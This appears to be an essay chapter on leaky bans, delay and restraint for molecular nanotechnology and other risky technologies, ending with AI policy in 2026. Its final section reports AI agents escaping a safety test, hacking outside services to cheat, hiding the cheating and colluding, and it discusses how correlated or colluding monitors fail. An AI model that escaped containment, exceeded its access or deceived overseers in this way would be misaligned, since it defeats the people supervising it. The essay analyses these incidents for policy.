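Reynolds argued that a ban that stopped 99.999 per cent of research, but missed a few projects in rogue states, would probably lead to as much harm as research without a ban, with none of its benefits. He thought it would make matters worse, because the rogue states would have a monopoly and everyone else would lack the means to respond. In its Guidelines in 2000, the Foresight Institute had made a similar argument about a ban that was 99.99 per cent effective.

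Taken literally, the figure undermines his argument. If the whole world's research would produce an assembler in ten years, and progress were proportional to effort, a hundred-thousandth of that research would take a million years. A secret project could move faster than this, because it can build on everything scientists published before the ban, and a determined government can expand it after others stop. But then the project is no longer a tiny share of the original effort, and the percentage is a poor measure of the danger.

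The claim also fails for dangers that grow with the number of people who hold the technology, which were Joy's main fear. With ten million holders, each with a one-in-a-million yearly chance of causing a catastrophe, disaster is almost certain. Stopping 99.999 per cent of them leaves a hundred holders and a yearly risk of 0.01 per cent. People who defy a ban are probably more dangerous than average. But even if each of the hundred were a thousand times as likely to cause a catastrophe, the yearly risk would be just under 10 per cent.

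The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty is a leaky ban, since North Korea left it and India, Israel and Pakistan never joined. Still, only nine countries have nuclear weapons now, while President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 might have them by the 1970s. The treaty is not the only reason the number stayed low, since many countries also relied on American protection, but few people would say that nine nuclear powers are as dangerous as 25.

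Bostrom made the case for a perfect ban more carefully. He thought imperfect regulation might be enough for chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, but that a single breach could be fatal with replicators able to live in the natural environment. This contrast is sound, because a factory that secretly makes a banned gas does limited damage and other countries have time to find it. In the 2010s, monitoring stations detected new emissions of one such gas, much of it from eastern China, and the emissions fell again within a few years. One self-copying machine, however, might do unlimited damage. But even if a single breach would be fatal, people still have reason to make it less likely or to postpone it.

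### An invented example

Reynolds was thinking mainly of a hostile state being the only one to get the technology. An example with invented numbers shows when a leaky ban would be worse than none in that case.

Suppose that, without a ban, 20 open programmes are trying to build the first assembler, and each has a 5 per cent chance of succeeding in any year. The chance that all of them fail for ten years is 0.95^200, or about 1 in 28,500, so the technology is almost certain to arrive within the decade. Now suppose that a ban stops all 20 but misses one covert programme, which works more slowly because it has to hide and has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding each year. Its chance of succeeding is 18 per cent within ten years (1 − 0.98^10) and 64 per cent within fifty.

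To find the expected harm, multiply the chance of success by the harm that success would do. The ban is worse than none if

*P*(covert) × *H*(covert) > *P*(open) × *H*(open),

where *P* is the chance that the technology arrives in the period and *H* is the average harm if it does. Over ten years, *P*(open) is almost 1 and *P*(covert) is 0.183. Covert success would therefore have to be about 5.5 times as harmful as open success for the ban to be worse. Over fifty years, it would have to be only about 1.6 times as harmful.

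The result depends heavily on the number of covert programmes. The table gives the chance that at least one succeeds, and how many times as harmful covert success must be for the ban to do more harm than good.

| Covert programmes | Chance in 10 years | Times as harmful | Chance in 50 years | Times as harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 18% | 5.5 | 64% | 1.6 |
| 2 | 33% | 3.0 | 87% | 1.2 |
| 5 | 64% | 1.6 | 99% | 1.0 |

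The other problems on Reynolds's list affect these numbers. If inspectors are bad at finding laboratories, more covert programmes survive. If the ban forbids only the final step, a covert team can use all the permitted work that leads up to it. If this raised the team's yearly chance of success from 2 to 20 per cent, it would have an 89 per cent chance of succeeding within ten years, and the ban would achieve very little.

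Better tools would also help the cheat. If the covert programme's yearly chance of success started at 2 per cent and doubled every decade as computers and microscopes improved, its chance of succeeding within twenty years would be 46 per cent instead of 33. Within fifty years it would be almost certain to succeed. A ban on only the final machine would not prevent these improvements.

The example treats the programmes as independent, although one might steal from another, and it counts only the first success. It also ignores the benefits of the technology. If the benefits outweighed the harm when open programmes succeeded, even a perfect ban would be a mistake, and the case against a ban would not need the argument about leaks. Reynolds seems to have believed something close to this.

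### How much worse would a cheat be?

A covert programme is more likely than an open one to belong to a government with hostile plans. It would probably also take fewer safety precautions, and its victims would have no warning. These are good reasons to think a covert programme's success would be worse, but they don't show that it would be five times worse.

There is also a limit to how much worse covert success can be than open success. Suppose the harm is a catastrophe such as the destruction of the biosphere, which is equally bad whoever causes it. If open success has a 10 per cent chance of leading to one, covert success would need a chance of about 55 per cent for the ten-year ban to be worse than no ban. If open success has a 20 per cent chance, the figure for covert success is 109 per cent, which is impossible. Anyone who puts the danger from open development above about 18 per cent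 should therefore prefer the ban for those ten years, however malicious the cheat is. Over fifty years the threshold rises to 64 per cent.

People who are very afraid of the technology in anybody's hands therefore have the most reason to accept a leaky ban, while those who expect responsible countries to handle it fairly well have more reason to reject one. Joy and Reynolds argued about verification, but they probably disagreed partly about how dangerous assemblers would be with no rogue state involved.

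The Soviet programme is a rare test of what happens when a major power secretly breaks a ban that its rivals mostly keep. The Soviet Union had a large advantage in germ weapons for nearly two decades and never used them in a war against the West. This is only mildly reassuring, because the United States could have replied to an attack with nuclear weapons, and the Soviet Union could not have used its germs to build missile defences or a bigger arsenal. A country that alone had assemblers might be able to build both.

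One violation of a ban might also lead to others. Freitas compared careless builders of replicators with the "script kiddies" who release computer viruses they could not have written themselves. He retold a journalist's visit to an Austrian programmer who had put a virus generator online. The journalist typed in a name, chose what to destroy from a list, and had a working virus. The program included a warning that spreading the virus was illegal. A government that secretly built an assembler would probably keep the design to itself, but a hobbyist who broke the ban might publish it, and that single leak could make the design available to everyone.

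### Who uses the delay

In the example, the first success takes about a year and a half on average without a ban and fifty years with one. The delay is worth a lot to the people who live safely through those decades, though they also go without the cures and cheap goods. As the period grows longer, however, the chance of success approaches 100 per cent with or without the ban. Covert success then needs to be only slightly worse than open success for the ban to increase the total harm. An indefinite leaky ban is therefore hard to defend if somebody will eventually break it and nothing else is done in the meantime.

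This changes if people use the time to build defences. Suppose defences would take fifteen years to build and would then prevent 90 per cent of the harm. Without a ban, the technology would almost certainly arrive before they were ready. With the ban, there is a 74 per cent chance (0.98^15) that the covert programme will not have succeeded by then. Over the full fifty years, the ban would be worse only if covert success were more than about 3.3 times as harmful as open success, compared with 1.6 times without defences.

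Freitas objected that a general ban would mainly slow down the people doing this work. He conceded in 2006 that a completely effective ban might in theory avoid the dangers, but he did not think anyone could block every group forever. The Foresight Guidelines similarly warned that the United States and other rule-following nations might be the only ones to fall behind.

His argument is strong against a ban on all research but much weaker against one that exempts defensive work, as his own proposed moratorium did for computer simulations. The Biological Weapons Convention allows research on vaccines and other protection, and Hughes pointed to later American work on biodefence as a benefit that a complete ban on dangerous germs would have prevented. But exempting defensive work usually makes a ban harder to check. It gives a cheat a good excuse, since anyone testing vaccines against anthrax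 needs anthrax, and in 2001 the United States opposed inspections partly to keep its biodefence research secret.

If Drexler was right that active shields require molecular assemblers, a ban on assemblers would have to end before the shields could be finished. The preparations people could make without assemblers would probably prevent much less than 90 per cent of the harm.

### Differential technological development

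Bostrom turned this into a general policy in 2002. He doubted that anybody could prevent a feasible technology with large commercial potential, but thought that people could influence how fast different technologies develop, and perhaps the order in which they arrive. He proposed delaying dangerous technologies and advancing protective ones, a policy he called differential technological development and which Sandberg also recommends. For biological weapons, for instance, it would mean promoting vaccines, sensors and protective gear while delaying the development and spread of the weapons.

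In the invented example, covert development has a 2 per cent chance of succeeding each year and defences take fifteen years, so the defences have a 74 per cent chance of coming first. That chance rises to 86 per cent if inspectors and export controls cut the yearly risk to 1 per cent, or if engineers instead finish the defences in half the time. Faster work on defences can thus be as valuable as a stricter ban, and governments may find it easier to agree on because nobody has to give anything up.

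If something speeds up attack and defence equally, little changes. Doubling the covert programme's yearly chance while halving the time needed for defences leaves the defenders' chance at 74 per cent. Bostrom similarly regarded developments that help attack and defence equally as neutral for security. But he made an exception for neutral work by countries "we identify as responsible", since it would increase their superiority over potential enemies. Other countries may disagree about which countries are responsible, and if each promotes its own neutral research for this reason, the result is an ordinary arms race.

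Bostrom wanted defences against molecular manufacturing in place before "many independent powers" had the means to attack with it. This allows one power, or a coalition, to have assemblers first and build the defences with them. That avoids the problem that shields may require assemblers, but it relies on something like Drexler's leading force. In this field, differential development is therefore hard to separate from control by a leading group, which the rest of the world would still have to trust.

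Bostrom also wanted superintelligence, an artificial mind far more capable than a human one, to arrive before advanced nanotechnology. It could develop defences quickly, which would shorten the period when replicators exist without shields against them. He accepted that superintelligence had its own dangers, but thought people would have to face these at some point anyway. The argument works only if superintelligence is safe enough for people to survive it and get its help.

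All these estimates depend on how likely a covert programme is to succeed, and 2 per cent a year is a guess. If the true figure were 0.1 per cent, because the machine was extremely hard to build or nearly useless until somebody had solved many other problems, the chance of covert success in fifty years would be only about 5 per cent. A leaky ban would then prevent most of the danger for half a century, even if nobody built any defences.

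## Was the technology bound to arrive?

How long a ban could last depends on how hard the banned machine is to build. Drexler, Forrest and Joy disagreed about policy, but all three expected somebody to build an assembler within a few decades unless people deliberately prevented it. Some prominent scientists thought nobody would ever build one, and nobody had by December 2026.

### The forecasts

Forrest thought that building the first assembler would require better engineering but no new scientific principles, so he regarded only its date as uncertain. He cited estimates of 2000 to 2030.

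Phoenix argued the point more fully in "Molecular Manufacturing: Start Planning", a 2003 article in the Federation of American Scientists' Public Interest Report. He wrote that molecular manufacturing would almost certainly arrive within three decades and might take only ten years. He thought it inevitable because it would be so useful that armed forces would develop it even if the public rejected it, and because better microscopes, computers and chemistry were making it easier every year. He guessed that a successful programme might cost billions of dollars in 2003 but only $100 million a decade later, which many companies and countries could afford.

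Drexler was more guarded by 2015. According to Open Philanthropy's *A conversation with Dr. Eric Drexler, January 23, 2015*, he did not expect nanofactories within ten years, though he thought a well-organised and properly focused effort might produce them in that time.

| Forecast | What it implied | Position in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Forrest, 1989 | An assembler between 2000 and 2030 | Four years left |
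| Joy, 2000 | A breakthrough quite likely by about 2020 | Did not happen |
| Treder, 2003 | The technology could arrive between 2013 and 2018 | Did not happen |
| Phoenix, 2003 | Possibly by 2013, almost certainly by 2033 | Early date missed, nearly seven years left |
| Drexler, 2015 | No nanofactory by 2025 without a focused effort | Correct |

The latest forecast dates have not passed, so some forecasts could still prove right. But Phoenix also predicted that molecular manufacturing would "surely become a priority within a few years", and it did not. His argument about armed forces assumed that the people who control military budgets would believe the technology could work.

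### Fingers, water and a vacuum

The best-known sceptic was Richard Smalley, who had won a Nobel Prize in Chemistry for discovering a new form of carbon. In 2001 he wrote that self-replicating mechanical nanobots "are simply not possible in our world" (quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*). He argued that a machine that places atoms one by one would need several fingers to control all the atoms around the point of reaction, and that these fingers, being made of atoms themselves, would be too fat to fit. He also argued that an atom that stuck to a finger well enough to be carried might not come off at its destination.

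Drexler replied in 2003 with an open letter, one of the four letters in the exchange that Baum (2003) introduced in *Drexler and Smalley make the case for and against 'molecular assemblers'*. Drexler wrote that he had never proposed such fingers. His machines would move reactive molecules, whose atoms are held together by ordinary chemical bonds, and enzymes and ribosomes already build precisely without fingers.

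Smalley focused on the enzymes, arguing that they work only in water, so they cannot make anything that is unstable in water, and that biology cannot produce a crystal of silicon, or steel, copper or aluminium. He said that if Drexler wanted chemistry as selective as an enzyme's but without water, he would have to describe a kind of chemistry that scientists had failed to find for centuries.

Drexler answered that a nanofactory would contain no enzymes. Its machinery would bring each molecule to one chosen place and keep it away from everything else it might react with, whereas in a flask molecules collide at random and chemists rely on differences in reactivity to get the right product. He calculated that suitable reactions could run about a million times per second, as reliably as the switches in a computer. If a reaction gave the wrong product, engineers could change the position, the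 molecules or the target.

In his last letter Smalley accepted that pushing two molecules together would cause a reaction, but said it would usually be the wrong one. The atoms have to follow a particular path through a space of many dimensions, and an arm that moves in only a few directions cannot guide them along it. He suspected that only "a very, very short list" of reactions would work reliably.

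Smalley's argument about water was the weaker part of his case. Phoenix pointed out that cells make minerals such as magnetite and silica under water. The National Research Council's *Molecular Self-Assembly* (2006), a chapter in its review of the federal nanotechnology programme, adds that engineers had already modified biological systems to work in conditions far outside those of a living cell. But neither fact shows that a dry mechanical tool can do chemistry. Smalley's doubt about how many reactions such a tool could perform was more serious, since a factory limited to a few reactions could make few products. Only experiments could settle that question, and in 2003 Drexler had mostly calculations.

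### Where the money went

According to Baum, Smalley also believed that talk of danger threatened public support for nanotechnology. Drexler replied that the danger made research by the United States and its allies more urgent, and that false reassurance would eventually provoke a backlash.

Companies in the new industry had a similar worry. According to a 2004 commentary in The New Atlantis, which was sympathetic to Drexler, an earlier version of the 2003 nanotechnology act ordered a study of whether molecular manufacturing was feasible. The final version instead ordered a study of "molecular self-assembly", in which molecules arrange themselves without guidance. An official of the NanoBusiness Alliance, which represented the industry, admitted that the group had asked Senator John McCain's staff to remove the original study. In the commentary's view, the change made the study useless because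 chemists had already achieved self-assembly.

The complaint was too pessimistic, because the National Research Council's committee also examined the broader question. It found no decisive error in Drexler's calculations but did not accept them as a forecast, and it concluded that nobody could reliably predict the error rates, speed or energy efficiency that such manufacturing might reach. The committee compared the work to Konstantin Tsiolkovsky's 1903 paper on space travel by rocket and to later studies of space elevators. Rockets have since reached space, but nobody has built a space elevator, so the comparison is consistent with either success or failure. The committee recommended funding experiments to test the theory.

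No large programme followed. When Open Philanthropy looked into the subject in 2015, it found no scientific consensus on feasibility and no focused effort to develop the technology. The US government was then budgeting more than $1.5 billion a year for nanotechnology of all kinds. The physicist Richard Jones, who doubted parts of Drexler's plan, estimated that about $150 million over ten years, or about one per cent of that budget each year, would significantly enlarge the field.

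Some of the scepticism was circular. Open Philanthropy quotes a 2004 report by Britain's Royal Society and Royal Academy of Engineering, which observed that no funding agency had supported research on Drexler's machines and that experimenters had made no progress. The report said this was because most scientists thought the machines were impossible. But if agencies refuse to fund experiments because scientists are doubtful, the lack of progress is poor evidence that the scientists are right.

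### What researchers could build by 2026

Better evidence came from CBN Nano Technologies, a company in Ottawa whose researchers include Freitas and Merkle. An ordinary scanning tunnelling microscope moves a sharp metal tip over a surface. The tip makes a poor chemical tool because researchers seldom know exactly how the atoms at its end are arranged. In *Inverted-Mode Scanning Tunneling Microscopy for Atomically Precise Fabrication*, Barrera and colleagues (2025) reversed this setup by attaching specially designed molecules to a silicon surface and moving a flat-ended silicon chip above them. Each molecule helps to image the chip and can also react with it.

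They used these molecules to pull single hydrogen atoms off the chip. They succeeded in 27 of 28 attempts, according to Biostasis' *Mechanosynthesis*, a commentary from a cryonics newsletter whose publisher hopes the technology will one day repair frozen patients.

Cowie, Deimert and colleagues (2026), in *Atomically precise mechanosynthesis of carbon structures on hydrogenated Si(100) by inverted-mode STM*, went on to add atoms. Their tool is a rigid cage of atoms on three legs, holding up a pair of carbon atoms with an iodine atom as a cap. They worked in a vacuum at 4 kelvin, or about −269°C, in the following steps:

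1. Remove two hydrogen atoms from the chip to expose the silicon where the carbon will go.
2. Raise the voltage to knock the iodine cap off the tool.
3. Line up the tool with the target and turn the voltage off.
4. Push the two surfaces together in steps of 50 trillionths of a metre until the carbon bonds to the silicon.
5. Pull them apart, so that the bond between the carbon and the tool breaks.
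6. Move to an unused tool molecule and inspect the result.

The carbon pair ended up in the intended place and form in 184 of 197 attempts, or 93 per cent. The researchers also arranged nine pairs in an X, and added a second pair to one already on the surface to make a chain of four carbon atoms.

Results were less predictable on bare silicon. Blue, Morin and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Atom-by-Atom Fabrication*, found that the same tool left its pair of carbon atoms behind in only 107 of 197 attempts. In many others it pulled out a silicon atom instead. The pair hangs from a germanium atom, and by their calculations that bond is almost exactly as strong as the new bond between carbon and silicon, so it is hard to predict what will happen when the surfaces separate. They then made a tool with shorter legs, replacing the germanium with a carbon atom that holds the pair more tightly. It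 removed a silicon atom in all 63 attempts at 4 kelvin and all 100 at 77 kelvin.

These experiments largely answer Smalley. The carbon came off the tool in a vacuum, without an enzyme or extra fingers. His remark that pushing molecules together usually gives the wrong reaction fairly describes the original tool on bare silicon, where about half the attempts went wrong. But changing the tool or preparing the surface largely solved the problem, as Drexler had said it could. The company has so far shown only a few reliable reactions, however: removing hydrogen, removing silicon and adding carbon in pairs.

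A nanofactory is still very far away. In one sequence, Cowie and colleagues made four transfers to build two neighbouring four-atom chains, with success rates of 93, 97, 92 and 84 per cent. If the steps are independent, the whole sequence works about 70 per cent of the time, and a sequence of a hundred steps at 93 per cent each would work about once in 1,400 attempts. Inspecting and correcting each step would improve the odds, and Blue and colleagues removed some stray silicon atoms that an earlier step had left behind. Even their perfect record of 163 successes in a row is statistically compatible with a failure rate of nearly 2 per cent.

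Speed is a bigger obstacle. The X contains 18 carbon atoms, whereas Drexler allowed a billion atoms for his replicator. If each transfer of a pair of atoms took one minute, a figure chosen for illustration, placing a billion atoms would take about 950 years. Drexler assumed a rate of a million atoms per second. The operators also need a new tool molecule for every transfer.

The other route to molecular manufacturing goes through biology. In 1981 Drexler suggested starting with designed proteins that would form simple machines, which would then help to build better ones. In *AI has unblocked progress toward generative nanotechnologies*, he says that protein design proved "remarkably difficult" and describes forty years of disappointing progress. He thinks deep learning has now removed that obstacle, through programs that predict a protein's shape from its sequence, such as AlphaFold, and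 others that generate new designs. He still expects the route to require several more generations of materials and devices after the first protein machines.

### Why it has not arrived

One explanation is that molecular manufacturing is impossible. The work in Ottawa makes it much harder to believe that the basic chemistry can't work. But perhaps no factory could ever be fast, accurate and efficient enough to be useful, and the National Research Council's uncertainty about this has not been resolved.

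Drexler blamed slow progress on a lack of focus. In a letter of advice to the president, written for the website Edge, he complained that researchers regarded machinery as old-fashioned and preferred fashionable subjects such as biotechnology and microelectronics. He told Open Philanthropy in 2015 that disagreement about feasibility and which route to take was stalling progress. Others doubted this explanation. IEEE Spectrum's *Is a lack of government funding holding back molecular nanotechnology* accepted that back-room politics might have influenced the budget, but questioned whether money could explain the missing experiments. Jones thought progress was slow mainly because the science was inherently hard.

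The history of protein design supports Jones. Biologists and drug companies wanted designed proteins for reasons unrelated to assemblers and spent heavily on the problem for decades, but it still took forty years to solve. More money for molecular manufacturing might have advanced the work with microscopes, but it probably would not have solved protein design much sooner, since the solution needed large databases and powerful computers. The most likely explanation for the delay is that the technology was much harder than its supporters expected, and that scepticism about it then kept away money that might have made up some of the lost time.

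None of this amounts to successful avoidance, because the people who declined to develop the technology mostly doubted they could build it. No government adopted the ETC Group's moratorium or Joy's relinquishment. Agencies that refused to fund assemblers generally did so because they expected the work to fail or wanted results sooner. Fear played an indirect part, because the industry's wish to distance itself from alarming predictions helped keep molecular manufacturing out of the 2003 act. But the lobbyists were trying to protect their funding, not to keep the world safe from assemblers.

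The long delay weakens Drexler's argument that the technology was unstoppable. In 1986 he thought biochemistry would lead to it through small steps that each paid for themselves. In his 2003 letter to Smalley, he wrote that "a collection of uncoordinated science projects" could not achieve it, and that it needed a coordinated engineering effort. If the later statement is right, molecular manufacturing will arrive only if people decide to build it, and they could choose not to.

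It may also be easier to notice than he feared. The paper by Blue and colleagues has 58 authors, and their most elaborate structures involved removing about ten silicon atoms. A hacker working alone is not going to do this soon. The people Open Philanthropy interviewed thought a sudden dangerous advance was very unlikely to surprise a close observer of the field, unless it came from a secret programme on the scale of the Manhattan Project. They disagreed about how plausible such a programme was.

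### Technologies that people have held back

The people who could have funded molecular manufacturing were never really tempted by it, so the evidence about restraint has to come from other technologies. The research group AI Impacts has looked for "resisted technological temptations", where people could have pursued something valuable but largely chose not to. Its cases include nuclear power, vaccine challenge trials and geoengineering.

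In a challenge trial, researchers deliberately infect vaccinated volunteers to find out quickly whether a vaccine works. Tens of thousands of people offered to take part in such trials for COVID-19 in 2020, but no country tested a vaccine this way before regulators had approved several based on slower trials. Countries refused to use a method that already existed, and this delayed knowledge of whether the vaccines worked by months at most.

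Restraint on nuclear power has varied by country. Germany closed its last reactors in 2023, while China was building more than any other country. In geoengineering, Harvard researchers spent years planning a small balloon experiment on reflecting sunlight and abandoned it in 2024 after strong opposition. By then a start-up, Make Sunsets, had already released balloons carrying sulphur dioxide without waiting for anyone's agreement.

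These examples show that restraint is possible despite strong incentives, not that it is always wise. Katja Grace of AI Impacts has pointed to vaccines against group A streptococcus, a bacterium that kills roughly half a million people a year. An early trial raised fears that such a vaccine might cause the disease it was meant to prevent, and an American regulation discouraged development from 1979 until regulators withdrew it in the mid-2000s.

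#### Editing inherited genes

Heritable genome editing changes an embryo's DNA in a way that the resulting person can pass on to their children. It is a better test than most of whether a technology is bound to arrive, because the tools are cheap and many laboratories have them. Baylis, Darnovsky and colleagues (2020), in *Human Germline and Heritable Genome Editing*, found that 75 of the 96 countries with relevant policies prohibited using edited embryos to start a pregnancy, and that none explicitly allowed it.

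The Chinese researcher He Jiankui edited human embryos anyway, to try to make them resistant to HIV, and in November 2018 he announced the birth of twin girls from those embryos. A third child was born the following year. Scientists around the world condemned him, and a Chinese court sentenced him to three years in prison.

Rules against editing embryos for a pregnancy had failed by 2018 if they were meant to prevent it entirely, but they had worked well if they were meant to keep it rare, since no wave of imitators followed. Three edited children threaten nobody else, whereas one foraging replicator might, so a record that is excellent for gene editing could be disastrous for assemblers.

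The temptation to edit embryos is also weaker than it looks, because couples at risk of passing on a serious disease can usually have their embryos tested and choose a healthy one. Many scientists think editing is still too unsafe to try, so some of the restraint may disappear as the technique improves. In May 2025 three professional societies for cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year moratorium rather than a permanent ban. The same year, the American start-up Preventive announced that it had raised $30 million to study whether editing embryos could be made safe.

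#### Mirror life

The closest recent parallel to the fear of gray goo concerns mirror-image bacteria. Many of life's molecules can exist in left- and right-handed forms, like gloves. Every known organism builds its proteins from left-handed units and its DNA from right-handed ones. Chemists can make the mirror-image versions, and some biologists hoped eventually to build a whole bacterium from them.

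In December 2024, Adamala, Agashe and 36 other scientists warned against creating mirror bacteria, whose molecules would be mirror images of those in natural bacteria. Immune systems recognise invaders largely by the shape of their molecules, so they might fail to detect a mirror bacterium. The viruses and other microbes that normally keep bacteria in check would probably struggle to attack it too. It could therefore spread with little resistance and cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants. The scientists thought it would take at least ten years before anyone could build one. *Confronting risks of mirror life* recommended that scientists not create one unless compelling evidence emerged that it would be safe, and that funders refuse to support the attempt.

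Kate Adamala had been working toward a mirror cell but stopped. This is much closer to real avoidance than anything in the history of assemblers, because people with the relevant skills gave up a goal they considered dangerous before anyone could reach it. Their position gained support in 2025, when a UNESCO bioethics committee recommended a precautionary global moratorium on creating mirror cells.

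Mirror bacteria are easier to give up than assemblers because little would be lost and a rival would gain no obvious advantage. The main practical benefit of mirror molecules is that the body breaks them down slowly, which could make drugs last longer, and chemists can make these molecules without a living mirror cell. A mirror bacterium also seems to be a poor weapon, since whoever released it would have no protection from it. Drexler's nanofactory, by contrast, might make a country rich and perhaps unbeatable.

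The campaign has also had to decide where to draw the line. It opposes mirror organisms but supports research on mirror molecules, so it resembles Freitas's ban on foraging replicators more than Joy's relinquishment. A mirror ribosome is hard to classify. It would produce mirror proteins cheaply for drug research, but it would also be a large step toward a mirror cell, and scientists disagree about whether to build one. Nobody can make a mirror organism yet, so it will be years before anyone knows whether the campaign has worked.

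### Never, later and by someone else

None of these cases refutes Bostrom's technological completion conjecture, that people will eventually obtain every important capability unless research effectively ceases. Human gene editing is barely a decade old and the warning about mirror life is two years old, so they are little evidence of what people will do over centuries. The conjecture is also difficult to test, because its defenders can always say that a missing technology will come later or was never important.

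The conjecture matters less for policy than it seems to, because most of Drexler's and Forrest's objections to slowing down depend on a claim about the next few years, that if we don't build the technology, someone else soon will. The evidence for that claim is mixed. A start-up went ahead where Harvard had hesitated, and He Jiankui broke a rule that almost everybody else kept. But the United States declined to make molecular manufacturing a priority in 2003, and no other country is known to have built an assembler or come close in the following 23 years.

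This is limited comfort. Other governments may have ignored assemblers because they shared American scientists' doubts, and a convincing demonstration could change their minds quickly. None of the resisted technologies offered a decisive military advantage, so we can learn little from them about how governments would behave once they believed such an advantage was within reach. The Soviet Union's secret germ-weapons programme is a more worrying precedent.

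Still, forty years have passed since *Engines of Creation*, about as long as the nuclear standoff had lasted when Drexler wrote it. Governments used little of that delay to make the preparations he wanted, and no agency is responsible for watching for the first assembler.

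## The same four responses applied to artificial intelligence

Drexler's chapter on strategy also covers artificial intelligence (AI), which engineers have built, although nobody has built an assembler. He rejected the same policies for both technologies, for the same reasons. He wrote that computer technology leads to AI in small steps with no natural place to stop, and that inspectors would struggle to find AI software because it is "intangible". He also warned that AI systems able to build better AI systems would bring an explosion of capability whose effects would be hard to anticipate.

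Something like this may be starting. In November 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, estimated that models from the American company Anthropic were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. It attributed most of the acceleration to the use of AI in the research itself, according to Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026). All four responses now have advocates, who are arguing about a technology already in use.

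### Tests that did not stay sealed

Much of the recent alarm comes from failed containment. In July 2026 more than a thousand agents (AI programs that carry out tasks by themselves) escaped from a safety exercise at OpenAI. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that they hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to find answers for their assignment. They also tried to hide their cheating and acknowledged to one another that they were breaking their supervisors' rules.

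MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026) adds that OpenAI later acknowledged access to four other services. Anthropic disclosed that its Claude models had entered the real systems of three organisations during outside tests, and Meta disclosed that one of its models had hacked another company. In Meta's case, a mistake in setting up the test had given the model internet access. In its September assessment, Anthropic counted a fourth incident and blamed a similar mistake.

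These incidents bear on Drexler's proposal for sealed laboratories. He thought that containing simple replicators would not be very hard, since they would have no intelligence and nobody would design them to escape. Nobody designed OpenAI's agents to escape either, but they could look for a way out when leaving would help them finish a task. Drexler's laboratory was also meant to keep objects in while letting information out. An AI model is itself information and can do harm by sending messages to other computers, so the channel that lets results out of the laboratory could also let out the model or its harmful messages.

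Better isolation would have prevented at least the cases that began with a mistaken connection. A computer with no link to the internet still contains an agent fairly well. But much of an agent's value comes from using websites and other people's software, so developers have a strong reason to connect it eventually.

Drexler hoped that AI systems would check and balance one another. He was relying on redundancy, which works well only if the parts fail independently. Suppose that each of three monitoring programs misses 10 per cent of dangerous actions. If their errors are independent, only 0.1 per cent of dangerous actions get past all three. If the programs are copies with the same blind spot, or if they collude, 10 per cent still do. OpenAI's agents cooperated in the cheating, which is a poor sign for monitors built from the same model. Drexler recommended using several different designs,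 and monitors from rival developers would come closer to meeting that recommendation.

### Giving up superintelligence

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar cited these escapes when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 23 September 2026. Their summary of the bill, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that can match or exceed human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could easily be modified to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity.

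The ban would be permanent. The bill would also pause all advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules and begun to review models. Courts could dissolve a company that broke the law and send individuals to prison for up to 20 years, which the sponsors compare to the penalties for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons.

This resembles Joy's relinquishment because it would give up superintelligence altogether, including whatever cures or wealth it might bring. One could also call it prevention, since people could go on using ordinary AI. The pause is closer to the ETC Group's moratorium, but it has a clearer end, because a government can tell whether a department has issued rules more easily than whether society has reached a broad understanding.

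In WYSO's *Texas Rep. Greg Casar discusses bill to temporarily pause advanced AI development* (2026), Casar argued that winning the race would be no use to the winner, and compared the finish line to the edge of a cliff. In Drexler's picture, by contrast, the country that gained nanotechnology first would dominate the others. If nobody can control superintelligence, a rival who builds it gains nothing, and the usual reason for refusing to stop first is much weaker, though the rival has to believe this too.

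The bill also has supporters inside the industry. The Los Angeles Times article *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) quotes Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, a safety researcher at OpenAI, who said superintelligence could go "extremely right or extremely wrong" and that people should not be playing such games. Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind speaking for himself, thought existential catastrophe was the most likely outcome of the current path. Drexler had predicted that campaigns to suppress research would alienate worried researchers, but some of them have joined this campaign.

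The main objection is still Drexler's, with China replacing the Soviet Union. RedState's *Sanders' Gift to Beijing* (2026) quotes Daniel Castro, president of the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a think tank, who thought China probably wouldn't stop if the United States did. It also quotes the AI researcher Gary Marcus, who thought a permanent, unilateral ban on all research into superhuman AI was too broad but found parts of the bill defensible.

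Casar's answer includes an argument that nobody could have made about assemblers. He told WYSO that Chinese developers train their models on American ones, so a pause in the United States would slow China as well, especially alongside export controls. This is plausible up to a point. During a pause, Chinese developers would have no new American models to train on, but they could still use those already released. A pause would do little to stop them from catching up with today's American models, but it might slow them considerably after that.

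Some people leading AI companies say they would slow down if others did. According to *Sanders, Ocasio-Cortez Announce AI Data Center Moratorium Act*, from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind said he would support a pause if he knew that other countries and companies were also pausing, and Dario Amodei of Anthropic said he was in favour of trying to slow down if other countries did. These statements commit them to nothing until somebody can verify that the others have stopped. But they suggest that verification matters more for AI than it did for assemblers, which had no developers ready to pause if others did.

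Reason mainly objects to where the bill draws the line. Besides superintelligence, the bill would outlaw any system with one of six "precursor" traits, defined as those that "could lead to" superintelligence. These include the capacity to automate or greatly accelerate AI research and the ability to get around restrictions and hack into computers. In their press release, the sponsors describe today's models as able to do both, so the ban would cover systems already in use. The sponsors may well intend this, since they also want to pause advanced development. But it shows that Drexler was right that a stopping place is hard to find, because a limit set safely short of superintelligence would also ban products that people now rely on.

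### A freeze by court order

On 12 November 2026, four nonprofit groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They want a judge to forbid these companies to develop or deploy any system more capable than their current best model (Athrappully, 2026, *AI Labs Say Their Tech Could Kill Everyone*). The groups are suing under California's unfair competition law, and accuse the companies of endangering public health and other people's computers. They argue in the complaint that "no other industry is allowed to treat its own development of unsafe products" as inevitable (quoted in Boston 25 News, *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models*).

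In their complaint, the plaintiffs support their case with a 10 November filing in which Anthropic, one of the defendants, warned investors that the entire insurance industry might be unable to underwrite a catastrophic AI incident. Forrest had made the same point about the developers of assemblers.

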